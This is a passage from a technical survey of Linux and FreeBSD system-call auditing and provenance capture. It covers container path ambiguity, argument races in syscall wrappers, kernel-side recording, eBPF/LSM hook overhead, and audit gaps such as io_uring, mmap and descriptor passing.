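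Tools that identify files by path treat different files with the same path as one file. Chen and colleagues describe a process in a container and a process on the host that each read their own `/etc/passwd`. SPADE, a provenance system that uses Linux Audit, produces a graph in which both processes read the same file. If someone changed the container's copy, the graph would make it look as if the change could have reached the process on the host. Labeling each process with its container doesn't solve this, because both processes are still connected to the same file. Chen and colleagues found the same ambiguity in the monitoring tools Sysdig and LTTng, and in the isolation features of FreeBSD and Solaris.

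CLARION, their extension of SPADE, reconstructs the path on the host from earlier system calls. It relies on a pattern that they confirmed in the container systems Docker, rkt and LXC. The container's first process uses `chdir` to enter the directory that will become the container's root, and then makes it the root with `chroot` or a similar call, `pivot_root`. CLARION works as follows:

1. It remembers the last directory that each process entered with `chdir`.
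2. When a process changes its root directory, CLARION stores the remembered directory as that process's prefix.
3. It attaches the prefix to the paths in the process's later file records.
4. When the process creates a child, CLARION gives the child the same prefix.

The graph then shows two files, each with its path on the host and its path inside the container. Chen and colleagues report that CLARION adds less than 5% to the system's overhead.

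The method requires the complete sequence of calls. Garfinkel advised against using past calls to maintain a copy of the kernel's state, because Janus had done this for sockets and its copy became wrong when it missed a call that duplicates descriptors. CLARION keeps a similar copy of each process's root directory, so the prefix will be missing or wrong if Linux Audit drops the `chdir` record or monitoring begins after the container has started.

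A bind mount can also give one file two paths, because it makes a host directory visible inside a container under a different path. CLARION's graph connects the two directories with an edge for the `mount` call, and an investigator has to follow that edge to see that both paths lead to the same file. The file's device and inode numbers are the same under both paths, so an investigator can match them without tracing the mount.

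These numbers would normally also separate the container's `/etc/passwd` from the host's, so the event above had enough information to distinguish the two files, but not to tell which container the file belonged to. The kernel can also reuse the device number for another file system after the container stops. The leading `00` in `00:2e` means that the file system has no disk device of its own, and the kernel assigned the second number when it mounted the file system.

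ConProv, which Deng and colleagues presented in 2024, also addresses unreliable absolute paths in containers. According to Houssel and colleagues, it collects events with eBPF programs instead of Linux Audit and adds security details, such as which of root's privileges a process used. But it monitors only nine kernel interfaces and lost more than 97% of the events in their benchmark.

### Which fields identify the file

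The best way to identify an opened file is to record the device and inode numbers from the lookup the kernel acted on, together with the result of the call. To show how the program reached that file, the log must also include the pathname, the starting directory, the root directory, and the mount namespace. A container ID can replace the last two if the investigator can still find out how the container was set up.

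A relative pathname can start from a directory other than the one in the CWD record. In Chen and colleagues' event, the first argument to `openat`, `a0=ffffff9c`, means the working directory. A program can instead pass the descriptor of another directory, and the investigator then has to find the earlier call that opened that directory.

The device and inode numbers identify the file exactly from the moment of the lookup for as long as the file exists and its file system stays mounted. After that, an investigator needs records of deletions, mounts and restarts to know whether the same numbers still refer to the same file. The numbers also don't identify the file's contents, because a program can rewrite a file without changing its inode number. In January, inode 5202 and its device number could show that the program had opened December's summary, but not that the summary still contained the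 figures the program had printed.

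## Recording inside the kernel and what it fixes

A log can name the wrong file because the monitor and the kernel read an argument or look up a name separately, and something changes in between. Some developers have tried to prevent this by making the kernel use the wrapper's copy of the argument. Others stopped using the wrapper and logged the copy that the kernel was going to use.

### Repairs that keep the wrapper

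In April 2003, Pawel Jakub Dawidek proposed a wrapper for auditing system calls on a mailing list of TrustedBSD, a project that adds security features to FreeBSD. The wrapper would copy a call's arguments into kernel memory, work on that copy, and write it back to the program's memory just before the real system call began. Watson (2003) pointed out in his reply, *Which approach should be taken for audit subsystem*, that this only moves the race, because another thread can still overwrite the arguments after the wrapper writes them back and before the kernel reads them.

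Watson also described workarounds from Niels Provos, the author of Systrace. Provos had considered writing the copy to a random address in the program's memory, which makes the text harder to find but leaves it writable. Making the memory read-only until the call ended would stop the race, but processors protect memory in whole pages, usually of 4,096 bytes. Other threads then couldn't write to anything else on that page, and calls that return results there would break.

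Provos chose a look-aside buffer instead. The wrapper keeps its copy of the argument in the kernel, and the kernel's copying routines use that copy rather than reading the program's memory again. Watson agreed that this works. It requires changing some of the kernel's most basic routines, and the kernel may have to hold a large amount of data until the call ends. In Watson's tests four years later, the Sudo log that relied on Systrace still showed false command lines, so at least that version of Systrace left them unprotected.

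Janus had a similar fix. According to Garfinkel, its kernel module looks up each intercepted call in a table to see which arguments are pointers. It copies the text they point to into a kernel buffer that belongs to the calling thread, then changes the pointers in the saved registers to point to the buffer. The policy process and the kernel both read the buffer, and no thread of the program can write to it.

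This is easy to check for correctness, but it took up about a quarter of the module's code. The kernel normally doesn't take a program's system call arguments from kernel memory, and the module has to turn off the check that prevents this during the call. Garfinkel also worried that if the module ever failed to replace a pointer, the program might get access to kernel memory.

Earlier versions of Janus avoided this risk by copying the arguments to a read-only region inside the program's own memory. A dedicated region doesn't have the problem Watson saw with protecting a page in place, because the program keeps nothing else there. But the program can ask the kernel to make the region writable again or to map something else over it, so Janus had to police every call that changes memory mappings. The developers dropped the design because they were concerned about getting that right and about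 speed.

The simplest repair leaves the arguments where they are and checks that nothing else can write to them. Janus could do this without changing the kernel, by reading the list of a process's memory areas in `/proc`. If an argument is in a private mapping of a file that might still reflect changes to the file, the monitor can read the argument and write the same bytes back, which forces the kernel to give the process its own copy. However, a multithreaded program can never pass the check.

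Most of these repairs are awkward for a tool that only keeps a log. They change what the kernel acts on or depend on being able to refuse calls, so a mistake in the tool can break the program it monitors. They also protect only the text of an argument, so semantic races through symbolic links remain possible.

They also all depend on the wrapper catching the call. In *Clair Obscur*, Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues (2025) examined recent wrappers that work by rewriting a program's machine code and found that they cannot reliably intercept every system call. Some may also corrupt the program's code or data.

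### A trusted process that makes the call

Garfinkel's next sandbox took a different approach to the file system problem. In Ostia, which Garfinkel, Pfaff and Rosenblum (2004), in *Ostia*, describe as a "delegating" design, the program never opens a file itself. A trusted process called the agent (an ordinary program with no connection to AI agents) does it instead:

1. The program calls `open`. A small kernel module blocks the call and passes control to a library that Ostia has loaded into the program's memory.
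2. The library sends the pathname to the agent through a local socket.
3. The agent checks the pathname against the policy and, if the policy allows it, opens the file.
4. The agent sends the resulting file descriptor back through the socket.
5. The program reads and writes through that descriptor without further help.

The agent checks and uses the same copy of the pathname, in memory that the program cannot write to. If the agent kept a log, it would contain the name the agent had passed to the kernel. Sandlock, the sandbox for code written by AI agents, applies the same idea to network calls.

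Delegation alone doesn't prevent symbolic link races, because an agent that checks a path and then simply opens it is still exposed to them. But the agent can control how it opens files, unlike a monitor that only filters another program's calls. Garfinkel had earlier described a safe method, in which the process follows the path one part at a time, reading each symbolic link explicitly and moving its own working directory along. No other process can change that directory, so each step starts from a known place. When Ostia appeared, Garfinkel and colleagues knew of no filtering sandbox that had solved symbolic link races.

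On a laptop with a 1.8 GHz Pentium 4, an `open` took 3.92 microseconds without a sandbox, 20.42 under Janus and 31.16 under Ostia, 7.9 times the normal time. Ostia was slower than Janus partly because its agent often makes several system calls to reach a policy decision, while Janus mostly compares strings. Building a small software package, which involves many file operations, took 24.5% longer under Ostia and 8.1% longer under Janus. Serving web pages, decompressing a file and encoding audio slowed down by less than 1% under either. The hardware is more than twenty years old, so only the general pattern is still useful. Delegation makes each delegated call much slower but barely slows programs that make few of them.

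Ostia was faster than Janus with many processes. It gave each process its own agent, while Janus sent every request through a single monitor. A million open calls divided among 100 processes took about 32 seconds under Ostia and 376 under Janus.

The harder objection is that the agent has to act as if it were the program, with the same working directory, user and group identity, and default permissions for new files. Ostia therefore keeps a copy of this state for each process, although Garfinkel had warned a year earlier that such copies come to differ from the kernel's. The agent cannot call `execve` for the program, because `execve` replaces the process that calls it. Ostia's kernel module therefore had to add a new call that starts a program from an already open file.

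Delegation would also make the kernel's audit trail harder to interpret. Because the agent makes the open call, the Linux Audit event would contain the agent's process ID and program name, and an investigator would need the agent's log to find out which program requested the file.

### Recording the kernel's copy

In *Q on audit, audit-syscall: insecure?*, Linda Walsh (2006) asked the kernel mailing list whether Linux Audit had the same well-known race as the wrappers, because a comment in its source code said it intercepted system calls at entry and exit. Walsh argued that if audit decoded the arguments at entry and the kernel decoded them again later, the integrity of the records was suspect. The only safe method Walsh knew of was to record the arguments after the kernel had moved them into its own memory.

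Walsh also explained why a developer might be tempted to use a wrapper instead. A wrapper needs code in just two places, before and after the common entry point for all system calls. Recording the kernel's copy means adding code to every call that matters for security, and then testing all of it.

FreeBSD accepted that drawback. Its audit code, which McAfee Research wrote under contract to Apple, consists largely of small functions that other parts of the kernel call while they carry out a system call. In FreeBSD's *audit_arg.c*, each function stores one item in the current thread's audit record and marks that field as valid. One stores a pathname, another a network address, and another the signal a process is sending. To identify a file, a function takes the vnode, FreeBSD's in-memory object for the file, and copies the file's owner, permissions, file system, inode number and generation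 number. A file system normally changes the generation number when it gives an old inode number to a new file, which helps distinguish the two files.

The audit function also copies a new program's arguments from the kernel's own buffer, which the kernel has filled by the time the function runs. The function doesn't read the calling program's memory again, so later changes to that memory can't affect the record. It records the arguments only if the administrator has turned that option on.

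Coverage depends on developers putting the right function in the right place for every call. According to Watson's manual page for FreeBSD's audit system, some calls produce no record and others produce records with incomplete arguments.

Most Linux system calls that take a pathname copy it from the program's memory with one shared kernel function, `getname()`, so audit can get the kernel's copy there without separate code in each call. Audit saved only the registers at entry and took the pathname from `getname()`, which already answered Walsh's question for pathnames.

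The arrangement was still clumsy because `getname()` returned a bare string. Audit kept its own list of the names used in the current call, and after the kernel looked one up, audit had to search the list for the matching entry before it could add the inode. In 2012, Jeff Layton's patch series *vfs: getname/putname overhaul* changed `getname()` to return a structure that holds the string and the address in the program's memory that it came from. The structure can also point directly to audit's entry for the name, so audit can sometimes skip the search (Layton, 2012). The kernel developers merged the central change, in which the structure is called `struct filename`.

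The saved address was also useful when the kernel had to restart a lookup, for example because a file server no longer recognized a reference the kernel had stored. Layton was working on such retries, some of which would call `getname()` a second time. With auditing on, `getname()` could now compare the address it was given with those of the names audit already held, and return the earlier copy if one matched.

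Layton's stated reasons for reusing the name were less work and tidier code, but reuse also matters for accuracy because it gives both attempts the same string. If the kernel fetched the name again for the second attempt, it might get different text, and the log could pair the name from one attempt with the result of the other.

Kernel developers have had to keep working on this mechanism. In April 2025, *fs: Fix filename init after recent refactoring* (Liu, 2025) repaired a change that had stopped `getname()` from saving the address. Later that year Al Viro, who maintains this part of the kernel, proposed removing the address comparison. He noted in *fs: touch up predicts in putname()* (Viro, 2025) that only a few places call `getname()` inside a retry loop and that they are easy to fix. If the kernel copies each name once, before the loop begins, there is no earlier copy to search for.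 In January 2026, Viro's series of 68 patches, *struct filename series* (Viro, 2026), reworked the structure more broadly. In that version, audit still shares the kernel's copies by holding its own references to them.

### The double fetch in `execve` records

Audit code inside the kernel can still read a program's memory separately. Linux Audit did this for `execve` arguments, and for years it read them more than once.

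When a program starts another, the audit event can include a record of the new program's arguments. The record is plain text, so an argument that contains certain characters has to go in as hexadecimal, like the command line in the PROCTITLE record. The function that wrote each argument therefore had to inspect it before deciding how to write it. Nemec (2016), in *CVE-2016-6136*, describes what it did:

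1. It fetched the whole argument from the program's memory and looked for characters that needed encoding.
2. It fetched the whole argument from the program's memory again.
3. It wrote the text from step 2 in the form that it had chosen in step 1.

This is the same check-to-use race, but inside the audit system. If the text changed between the two fetches, the argument in the record would differ from the one audit had inspected, and audit could log characters unencoded that it should have encoded. A user could then influence the log parser, which the encoding is meant to prevent.

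*audit: fix a double fetch in audit_log_single_execve_arg()* (Moore, 2016) repaired the function so that it fetches the data once into a kernel buffer, then inspects and logs the buffer's contents. The function does this in pieces for a long argument.

Moore also admitted to a "tiny white lie" about fetching once. The function still measures the argument's length in the program's memory before copying the text, because the record's layout requires the length early. Copying the whole argument first would avoid this but could need a wastefully large buffer. After the repair, the kernel uses the measured length only for logging and replaces it with a reliable one where it can. A wrong length can still reach the record, but it no longer affects how the function handles the text.

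Red Hat rated the flaw moderate and listed versions 5, 6 and 7 of its enterprise system as affected. Moore's patch came about two weeks after the public report. Red Hat released the fix for version 7 in November 2016 and for version 6 in February 2017.

Fetching the argument once guarantees that audit logs the same text it inspected. The repaired code still falls short of what FreeBSD does, because audit's fetch is separate from the one the kernel made to start the program. The risk of a mismatch is smaller than it would be at system call entry, because after a successful `execve` the kernel has replaced the old program's memory and ended the other threads that could have changed the argument.

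### LSM hooks, attempts and completed operations

An LSM hook runs later in the call than `getname()`, usually after the kernel has found the object and just before it allows access. In the earlier race, where another thread swaps `/tmp/foo` for `/etc/shadow`, a monitor at the hook for opening files gets the kernel's object for `/etc/shadow`, the file the program is about to open. Changing the path text or a symbolic link after that point doesn't change which file the kernel opens.

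The protection comes from the location. eBPF programs come in several types, and Houssel and colleagues compare four that monitors use:

- LSM programs attach directly to LSM hooks.
- Tracepoint programs attach to the kernel's tracepoints, including those at system call entry and exit.
- Kprobe programs attach to almost any kernel function by replacing an instruction with one that interrupts the processor.
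- Tracing programs also attach to kernel functions, but the kernel patches in a direct jump, which is faster than an interrupt.

Only LSM programs must attach at the later location. A kprobe or tracing program can attach to the system call, where it is vulnerable to argument races, or to the kernel function that runs the LSM hook, where the arguments are already in kernel memory. To judge a tool's records, an investigator therefore needs to know where its eBPF programs attach, not just that it uses eBPF.

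An LSM hook also loses some detail, because several system calls can lead to the same hook. For example, a program can create a file with `creat`, `open`, `openat` or `openat2`, and a record from the hook for new files shows that the file was new but not which call the program used.

A larger difference concerns operations that fail. A record made at system call entry shows only an attempt, because the kernel has not yet decided whether to permit the call. Houssel and colleagues point out that blocked attempts are valuable because they show what an intruder tried to do. In a provenance graph, however, they are errors, because a refused operation moved no data.

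Suppose a monitor logged the denied `open` of the SSH configuration at entry, and a tool turned it into an edge from `/etc/ssh/sshd_config` to `cat`. If `cat` then wrote an error message to a file, the graph would contain a path from the SSH configuration to that file, and an investigator might conclude that the configuration's contents had leaked. Linux Audit's event includes `success=no`, but this prevents the mistake only if the tool that builds the graph checks it.

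A monitor at system call entry needs a second attachment at exit to filter out refusals, and it has to match each result with the arguments it saved earlier. An LSM program often needs only one attachment. The kernel calls security modules one after another, so if the monitor's program comes last, it runs only for operations that every earlier module has allowed. The monitor therefore has no record of refusals, and an administrator who wants both an accurate graph and a list of attempts has to collect them separately.

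An operation that an LSM hook allows may still not complete, because the hook runs before the kernel finishes the operation. It can then fail for reasons unrelated to permission, such as a full disk or a lack of memory. The return value at system call exit is better evidence of completion. A provenance graph built only from LSM hooks can therefore contain operations that never finished, though the error is probably small in practice because most refusals come from permission checks.

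### What the hooks cost

Houssel and colleagues measured how much each type of eBPF program slows a machine down. Their host had 24 processor cores and ran Debian 12 with Linux 6.1. They ran three workloads in Docker containers and traced one kind of event in each:

- For the network workload, a client made 50,000 web connections to a server, and the programs traced accepted connections.
- For the file workload, a benchmark wrote 50,000 files of 512 KB each, and the programs traced file creation.
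- For the process workload, a script ran the `echo` program 50,000 times, and the programs traced the creation of processes.

Overhead is the increase in processor time compared with running the same workload without tracing. Each figure is the average of ten runs after ten warm-up runs, and the researchers fixed the processor's speed to keep power saving from distorting the results. All the programs recorded the same details about the process responsible. The table shows the overhead at the LSM location, with the kprobe and tracing programs attached to the functions that run the hooks.

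| Program type | What it captures | Network | File | Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSM | Arguments and verdict | 0.89% | 7.27% | 1.13% |
| Tracing | Arguments only | 0.82% | 7.01% | 1.04% |
| Tracing | Arguments and verdict | 1.22% | 10.01% | 2.04% |
| Kprobe | Arguments only | 1.10% | 8.99% | 1.10% |
| Kprobe | Arguments and verdict | 1.40% | 12.99% | 2.10% |

If a monitor needs only the arguments, tracing programs add slightly less overhead than LSM programs, though Houssel and colleagues consider the gap negligible given the variation between runs. If it also needs the verdict, the order changes because tracing programs and kprobes require an exit attachment. In the file workload, overhead was then 2.7 percentage points higher for tracing than for LSM, and 5.7 points higher for kprobes than for LSM. In the network workload, the three types differed by only about half a point, which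 few administrators would notice.

Where a monitoring program attaches also affects its overhead. The benchmark created 50,000 files and opened each one again to read it, so a program attached to the system calls ran 100,000 times and had to discard half the events. Attaching it at exit as well raised the count to 200,000 runs. The LSM hook for new files fired only 50,000 times. Some of the hook's advantage in this workload therefore comes from firing only when a file is created, and a monitor that had to record every open would not get the same reduction.

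Since Linux 6.0, an LSM program can also be limited to one container by attaching it to the control group, or cgroup, that holds the container's processes. Houssel and colleagues ran two identical containers and compared three ways of tracing only one of them. In the process workload, attaching the program to the cgroup added 0.45% overhead. The overhead was 0.85% when the program ran for every container and checked the cgroup itself, and 1.66% when the monitor logged everything and discarded the unwanted half later.

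These results come from small programs that each watch one kind of event on one machine. Full monitoring tools watch many more kinds of events and write longer records, and some lose a large share of their records.

### What a record from inside the kernel can still get wrong

A record made from the kernel's own data describes one moment. The FreeBSD function that copies a file's attributes requires its caller to hold a lock on the file, so the owner and permissions cannot change during the copy, but they can change once the kernel releases the lock. The PATH record for the SSH configuration shows that only root could read the file when the kernel looked it up. It would not show whether an administrator made the file readable by everyone a minute later.

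Recording inside the kernel can also miss information when a call fails early. Viro (2025), in *audit reporting (or not reporting) pathnames on early failures in syscalls*, asked what audit should log in such cases. In the code under discussion, `open` checks its flags before it copies the pathname. If the flags are invalid, the call fails before there is a kernel copy for audit to share. The event can include the error code and the address of the pathname, but not the name itself. A wrapper that read the name at entry would have had it, though the text might have changed by the time the call failed.

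The remaining source of error is the hook's code. A FreeBSD commit message describes a bug in the records of calls such as `openat`. When a program passed a relative pathname with a descriptor for its starting directory, the audit code ignored the descriptor and joined the pathname to the process's working directory, so it logged wrong paths.

This happened without a second thread or any change to the file system. Any relative path that a program opened through some other directory could get a false entry, even though the kernel made the record and had copied the string correctly. The developers made the audit code use the descriptor. They also moved the audit calls to where the kernel holds the lock on the process's descriptor table, so that the record and the operation start from the same directory.

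## Effects that leave no matching record

Even a well-placed hook records only the operations that reach it. A file can change, or its contents can end up in another process, with no event at the hook where an investigator would look. In such cases, the log usually has records of related calls, but nothing that connects them to the effect.

Garfinkel distinguishes direct from indirect paths to a resource. Most monitors watch the direct paths to a file, which are calls such as `open`, `rename` and `unlink` that name the file. Indirect paths are easier to overlook. For example, processes on one machine can communicate through a Unix domain socket, and a `bind` call that gives the socket a name in the file system also creates a directory entry. When a program crashes, the kernel may write a core dump, a file containing the program's memory, even though the program made no call to create a file.

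An audit rule for `bind` covers the socket. When a program crashes, Linux Audit records the signal that ended it but not the name of the dump file, which the log would also need.

### An open file passed to another process

A process can send an open file descriptor to another process through a Unix domain socket. Ostia's agent gave files to the sandboxed program this way, and some servers use the same method to hand connections to worker processes.

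Suppose process 700 opens `/srv/payroll.csv` as descriptor 5 and sends the descriptor to process 701, which receives it as descriptor 9 and reads from it. With rules for all the calls involved, Linux Audit would record the open by process 700, a `sendmsg` call, a `recvmsg` call, and reads from descriptor 9 by process 701. No record would show that descriptor 9 refers to the payroll file. The registers of `sendmsg` hold the socket's descriptor and a pointer to a message structure, which contains the descriptor being sent.

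Recording the descriptor transfer would restore the link. The record would need to identify both processes and include the file's device and inode numbers and the new descriptor number. Linux already has an LSM hook that runs when a process receives a descriptor through a socket, so a monitor using that hook could log the receiver and the file.

A monitor can also avoid depending on descriptor numbers. *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (2017) describes CamFlow, which attaches its own data to kernel objects and creates records at LSM hooks that run when a process accesses an object. The record of a read by process 701 then identifies the payroll file's inode, however the process got the descriptor. An investigator would still not know that process 700 had supplied the descriptor.

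### Files changed through memory

The `mmap` call makes a file's contents appear in a process's memory. If the mapping is shared and writable, the program can change the file without a `write` call, using the same processor instructions that it uses to change a variable. The kernel copies the changed memory to disk later.

The log can contain the `open`, the `mmap` and the `munmap` that ends the mapping. The descriptor is the fifth argument of `mmap`, and the SYSCALL record holds only the first four, so Linux Audit adds an MMAP record with the descriptor and the flags. These records show that the program could have changed the file while it was mapped, but not whether it did.

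*Information Flow Tracking for Linux Handling Concurrent System Calls and Shared Memory* (Georget, Jaume and colleagues, 2017) calls this a continuous flow, which one system call starts and another stops. A tracker receives no event for the individual reads and writes in between, so it has to treat information as possibly flowing the whole time.

Their model gives every container of information c, such as a file or a process's memory, a set of tags θ(c) for the sources that may have contributed to it. When information flows from c1 to c2, the tags of c2 become

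θ(c2) ∪ θ(c1)

The hard part is knowing when to do this. Suppose a program maps a report file at 10:00, reads a customer list at 10:10 and removes the mapping at 10:30. If the tracker updates the report's tags only at 10:00, the report won't get the customer list's tag, even though the program could have copied the list into it at 10:20. The tracker has to keep passing tags to the report until 10:30. If the program had instead read the list at 10:40, after removing the mapping, the report would not need the tag.

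Georget and colleagues used the Coq proof assistant to show that their method misses no flow in this model. They also proved that any method with smaller sets of tags would miss some possible flow, given that the tracker can observe only when flows start and stop. However, their method can report flows that never happened, since it gives the same result for a program that mapped the report and changed nothing as for one that copied the whole customer list into it.

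A monitor could reduce this uncertainty by logging the first change to each page of a shared file mapping, which the kernel usually detects because it has to write that page to disk later. The record would show that the process changed the file, but not what it wrote or where the data came from.

### Shared memory between processes

Two processes can also map the same memory and exchange data through it. The log can show both processes attaching to the memory, through `shmat` or `mmap`, and later detaching, but it doesn't record the exchange. A provenance graph therefore needs an edge in each direction between them for as long as they share the memory. If process A shares memory with B while B shares a different area with C, the graph must also allow for data passing from A to C.

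Recording every access to shared memory would mean interrupting the program each time it used that memory, which would defeat the purpose of sharing it. The practical improvement is to reliably record when the sharing ends, because otherwise the tracker has to assume that it continues.

### A helper service that acts for others

Garfinkel's example is `nscd`, the Name Service Cache Daemon. When a program needs an entry from the account list in `/etc/passwd`, the C library can request it from `nscd` through a Unix domain socket, so the program gets the information without opening the file.

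Linux Audit can record a program connecting to the `nscd` socket and `nscd` opening `/etc/passwd`, but these records don't link the program's request to the data in the reply. `nscd` keeps answers in memory, so it may have opened the file hours before the request. An investigator who searches for processes that opened `/etc/passwd` finds only `nscd`.

The service would have to supply the extra record, with the client's identity, the request, and the source of the answer. On Linux, it can get the process ID and user ID at the other end of a Unix domain socket from the kernel instead of relying on what the client claims. The work is divided the same way when an AI agent's tool acts on a request.

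### Work that the kernel performs later

The kernel often finishes a program's work after the call that requested it has returned. A `write` call normally copies data into the kernel's memory, and a kernel thread moves it to disk later. A log of disk activity would attribute the move to the kernel thread, but the record of the `write` call still shows the process that made it.

Since 2019, Linux has also had io_uring, an interface that lets a program send requests to the kernel without a separate system call for each one. The program and the kernel share two queues in memory. The program puts requests such as "open this file" in the submission queue, and the kernel puts results in the completion queue. The program can call `io_uring_enter` once to have the kernel process many requests. In another mode, a kernel thread watches the submission queue, so the program only needs to write to memory.

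System call auditing therefore covered little of what io_uring did. A rule could record calls to `io_uring_enter`, whose arguments include the number of requests, but the requests themselves were in io_uring's queue. The audit code also collects each event's details in a structure called an audit context, which it starts to fill when a thread enters a system call. Many io_uring operations run on kernel worker threads, which don't make system calls.

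In May 2021, Moore posted a first set of patches to close the gap, *Add LSM access controls and auditing to io_uring* (Moore, 2021). The version that the developers accepted that September, *audit,io_uring,io-wq: add some basic audit support to io_uring* (Moore, 2021), gives audit contexts to the worker threads and to the thread that watches the queue. It also adds audit calls immediately before and after the kernel carries out each operation. If the operation runs during a system call, its record joins that call's event. Otherwise, the operation gets its own event.

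### What a URINGOP record contains

The new record type is called URINGOP. Moore (2023), in *audit userspace problems with io_uring async ops*, printed the log of a test program that opened a file this way. Here are its three events with most fields left out:

```
287  SYSCALL  syscall=426 success=yes exit=1 a0=4 a1=1 ...
              pid=1499 auid=0 ... ses=3 comm="iouring"
     PATH     name="/tmp/iouring.4.txt" nametype=UNKNOWN
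288  URINGOP  uring_op=18 success=yes exit=0 ... pid=1499 uid=0
     PATH     name="/tmp/iouring.4.txt" inode=33 dev=00:22 ...
289  SYSCALL  syscall=426 success=yes exit=0 a0=4 a1=0 a2=1 ...
              pid=1499 auid=0 ... ses=3 comm="iouring"
```

System call 426 is `io_uring_enter`. In event 287, the program submits one request, and `exit=1` means the kernel accepted it. The PATH record has a name but no inode because the kernel had copied the pathname and left a worker thread to open the file. Event 288 records the open itself and includes the inode. In event 289, the program waits for the result. The `success=yes` in event 287 therefore shows only that the program submitted a request.

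A URINGOP record has the operation's number, its outcome, the process ID, and the user and group IDs that the kernel used. It has no argument fields, so event 288 doesn't show whether the program asked to read or write. The `exit=0` is the return value of a function inside the kernel, not a file descriptor as it would be for an ordinary `open`. The program gets its descriptor from the completion queue.

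The record also lacks `auid` (the login account) and `ses` (the login session). Moore had included `auid` in the previous version of the patch but removed it. Richard Guy Briggs, an audit developer at Red Hat, objected that something had started the operation and the record ought to identify it. Moore replied that there was no reliable way to capture either value, because a program can submit an operation and collect the result just by reading and writing shared memory. Briggs suggested using question marks as placeholders until someone found a solution, but Moore considered that a waste of space.

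Moore was confident about the ordinary user and group IDs, which io_uring sets correctly for each operation. In the test log, an investigator can also recover the login account by matching process 1499 across the three events, but this works only if the log has system call events from the same process. To restore the link in every case, the kernel would have to record who added each request to the queue, and Moore saw no practical way to do that.

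The log had all three events, but `ausearch`, the standard search tool, displayed only 287 and 289. Moore noticed because an automated test began to fail after a kernel change moved this kind of open to a worker thread. Steve Grubb, who maintains the audit tools, fixed `ausearch` in March 2023. Until then, someone relying on it could have concluded that the kernel had not recorded the open. Moore also found that the test needed a rule for opens through io_uring in addition to its rules for the system calls.

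### Operations that skip auditing

The 2021 patch marks some io_uring operations with a setting called `audit_skip`, so they produce no URINGOP record. These include reads, writes, simple sends and receives, splices, timeouts and requests for file attributes. Opening a file, connecting to another machine and accepting a connection are still audited.

The reasoning is that gaining access matters more than each later use of it. A busy server may open a file once and read from it thousands of times. In *io_uring, audit: don't log IORING_OP_RECV_ZC*, Robaina (2026) proposed skipping another kind of receive operation on the grounds that audit tracks the creation of files and sockets, not later reads. Moore approved the change but corrected the explanation, because audit also tracks connections and writes sent without a connection. Such a write can include its recipient's address, so no earlier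 record would identify the other machine.

An administrator who wants a record of every ordinary `read` system call can write a rule for it, though the log will be enormous. In 2021, administrators could not do this for io_uring reads. Briggs had assumed that they could change which operations were skipped, then realized that the kernel had no interface for it.

Moore has been strict about additions to the skipped list. In 2023, Briggs proposed adding an operation that gives the kernel hints about how a program will use memory. Moore (2023), in *io_uring,audit: don't log IORING_OP_MADVISE*, asked for evidence that the operation never reaches an LSM hook, and would not accept a colleague's recommendation as a reason for the change. If an operation reaches a hook, some security module may need to decide whether to allow it, so an investigator would probably want a record of it. Axboe (2023),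 in *io_uring,audit: don't log IORING_OP_MADVISE*, applied the change about a week later.

The arrangement was still in place in June 2026, when Axboe applied Robaina's patch (Axboe, 2026, *io_uring, audit: don't log IORING_OP_RECV_ZC*). Administrators can now restrict io_uring more selectively, however. Previously, the only strict option was to block it altogether, because seccomp couldn't filter requests whose details are in the queue and not in the registers. *io_uring cBPF filter support* (Axboe, 2026) describes new filters that run after the kernel has copied a request's details into its own memory, which avoids the double reading that makes system call wrappers unreliable. The kernel developers merged the filters for Linux 7.0, as Thorsten Leemhuis noted. The filters can only permit or deny an operation, so they add nothing to the audit trail.

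New system calls can cause a similar gap. Programs used to attach a file system with one call, `mount`, but recent versions of the standard tools use a series of calls that starts with `fsopen`. Linux Audit records `fsopen`, but programs pass the name of the file system type as a pointer, so the event doesn't contain it. In July 2026, Robaina proposed an FSOPEN record that takes the name from the kernel's copy, and Briggs (2026), in *audit: add FSOPEN record to log filesystem name*, reviewed and approved the code.

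### Whether LSM hooks cover every flow

An LSM hook for opening files runs whether the request comes through the `open` call or io_uring, because both use the same kernel code. A monitor built on LSM hooks therefore doesn't need a separate hook for each way of requesting an operation. Linux 6.14 also has fewer LSM hooks than system calls (265 against 407, by Houssel and colleagues' count). But the kernel developers placed these hooks to control access, and for that it can be enough to check a process once, when it obtains a pipe. A monitor that tracks data flow needs an event every time data moves through the pipe.

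Georget, Jaume and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying the Reliability of Operating System-Level Information Flow Control in Linux*, tested whether the hooks meet that stronger requirement. They analyzed Linux 4.3 with an extension to the GCC compiler, which represents each system call as a graph of the instructions it can execute. The analysis has four steps:

1. Mark the instructions that move information from one container to another.
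2. Trace every path from such an instruction back toward the start of the call, and discard the path if it passes an LSM hook.
3. For each remaining path, collect the conditions that would have to hold for the kernel to follow it.
4. Give the conditions to an automatic solver. If they contradict each other, the path is impossible.

The hooks cover a call completely if every path that moves information without passing a hook is impossible. A loop can produce infinitely many paths, so the analysis follows each path without repetitions and discards any conditions on variables that the loop changes.

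| Group of system calls | Complete coverage | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing files | 10 | None |
| Moving data through pipes | 0 | `splice`, `tee`, `vmsplice` |
| Network messages | 6 | `recvmmsg`, `sendmmsg` |
| Creating processes and starting programs | 5 | None |
| Message queues | 2 | `mq_timedreceive`, `mq_timedsend` |
| Memory | 8 | None |

Of the 38 calls, 31 passed. The best-known calls did well, and the gaps were mostly in specialized ones. `splice`, which moves data to or from a pipe without passing it through the program's memory, had no hook when both ends were pipes. `tee`, which copies data from one pipe to another, had no hook at all. `recvmmsg` and `sendmmsg` handle several network messages in one call, and Houssel and colleagues describe the gap in these two calls as affecting repeated messages.

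The results depend partly on human judgment. Georget and colleagues could find the hooks automatically, but they needed rules of thumb to find the instructions that move information. For three of the memory calls, the solver found possible paths without a hook, but they decided these paths were not real flows.

The memory calls passed because a hook runs when a process sets up a mapping. According to Houssel and colleagues, this line of work also found that Linux 4.3 had no hooks for removing a mapping or detaching from shared memory. A tracker built only on LSM hooks could detect when a continuous flow began but not when it ended, so it would have to keep adding tags after the flow had ended.

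CamFlow's developers maintain a separate kernel patch that includes the hooks Georget and colleagues proposed, along with some others. The *information-flow-patch* (2021) release is for Linux 5.15.4. Houssel and colleagues report that only some of the proposed hooks have been added to the standard kernel, and they consider it open whether the current set is complete. The results for Linux 4.3, a kernel from 2015, can't answer that question because both the system calls and the hooks have changed since then.

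*Runtime Verification of Linux Kernel Security Module* (2020) also lists missing hooks among the ways a kernel can manage access incorrectly. It compares the behavior of a running Astra Linux kernel with a formal specification. This check doesn't need rules of thumb about individual instructions, but it can find an error only on a path that the kernel takes during the test.

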